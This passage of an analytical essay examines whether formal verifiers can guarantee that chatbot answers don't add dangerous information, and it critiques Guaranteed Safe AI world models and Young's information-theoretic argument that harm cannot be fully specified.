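To judge whether an answer adds too much information, a verifier would need a formal description of the target and of the readers' beliefs, other sources and intentions. People have written down parts of each.

| Input | What people have written down | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The impermissible answers to a set of multiple-choice questions | A description of a dangerous ability that covers every method and wording |
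| Readers' beliefs | The probabilities that small language models give to those answers | Probabilities for the people who use a chatbot |
| Other sources | The complete training data of a safe model | Everything a reader could find and understand in the time available |
| Intentions | Functions that score what an attacker gains, and rough estimates of how many attackers there are | The probability that the person asking wants to do harm |

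The target is the easiest of these to write down, at least if it is narrow. Intentions are probably the hardest, because a burglar and a forgetful owner can ask the same question. Nobody seems to have written down all four for the same real case.

To avoid predicting exactly what people will do, Dalrymple and colleagues' world model can list a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning probabilities. The verifier must then show that the system is safe under every behaviour in the set. For text, this raises Dwork and Naor's problem again. The verifier must reject the weather report if the set includes the burglar with the note about the third lock, but leaving this burglar out means the guarantee doesn't cover them.

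Small errors in the world model also add up. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Each participant in the laboratory trial received about 900 answers. If the world model misjudged one answer in a thousand, a proof covering all of them would hold with probability at least 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 41%.

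Engineers can often use a weaker guarantee. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes systems in which an advanced controller only has to keep the system in a condition from which a simpler backup can return it to a safe state if something goes wrong. This could work for an electrical grid, but switching off a chatbot doesn't remove information that a reader has already learned from it.

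### Whether harm can be fully specified

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no amount of data or cleverness could produce a complete specification of harm. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) restates the argument briefly. Let O be the truth about what is harmful, treated as a random variable, and let I be the AI's specification. The theorem is that if H(O) > 0, meaning that there is any uncertainty about what is harmful, then

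> I(O; I) < H(O)

The specification always contains less information about harm than there is to know. Young attributes this to the data processing inequality and to harm being *external* to the specification.

The data processing inequality alone doesn't establish that result. It shows that the specification contains at most H(O) bits about harm, so the specification could still contain all H(O) bits. For example, let O be whether a randomly chosen three-digit code opens a lock whose code is 427. The entropy of O is 0.011 bits. A specification that approves 427 and rejects every other code determines O in every case, so it contains all 0.011 bits.

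The conclusion therefore depends on the premise that harm is external. In the ordinary sense, "external" means that something outside the document determines what counts as harm. But a lock's code is also external in this sense, because the manufacturer set it, and anyone who knows the code can write it down. The theorem follows only if "external" means that no specification can settle every case, which is what Young set out to prove.

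Young may still be right about harm in general. Doctors have argued about it for millennia without defining it completely, and they still face hard cases, such as deciding whom to treat first in triage. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write a complete specification soon, but it comes from the history of ethics, not from information theory. The theorem also doesn't show how large the gap is, so it would apply even to a specification that left one case in a billion unsettled.

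Young proposes measuring a specification's quality by the ratio I(O; I)/H(O). This would be a bad guide for a company, because a specification that labelled every harmful answer safe and every safe answer harmful would get a perfect score of 1. Its labels would still determine which answers were harmful.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more informative result, a lower limit on how many bits a safe reward function (the formal goal given to an AI agent) must share with the true one. The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Dangerous outcomes are rarely independent in this way. Someone who knows that a burglar in one bank vault is bad can guess the same about the next vault, so a short rule may cover many cases.

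The premise that no specification can settle every case is usually false for a narrow target. One can completely specify "this lock is open at six o'clock" or "this DNA sequence is on the prohibited list". Young accepts that physical harms may be easier to specify than others. But a narrow specification ignores all other harms, and the verifier must still work out whether an answer would lead someone to the target.

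Restricting the equipment someone would need to cause harm may be easier than judging the text an AI gives them. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens among the simpler early projects. Such a machine would check the requested sequence, so its verifier would need no information about what the person requesting it believes, has read or intends. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a deliberately cautious test for whether a virus could infect people, which would also reject some helpful gene therapies. In the five-step example, a machine like this would keep one step at zero for everyone who depends on it, however much a chatbot told them about the other four, but it would not stop someone who had an older machine.
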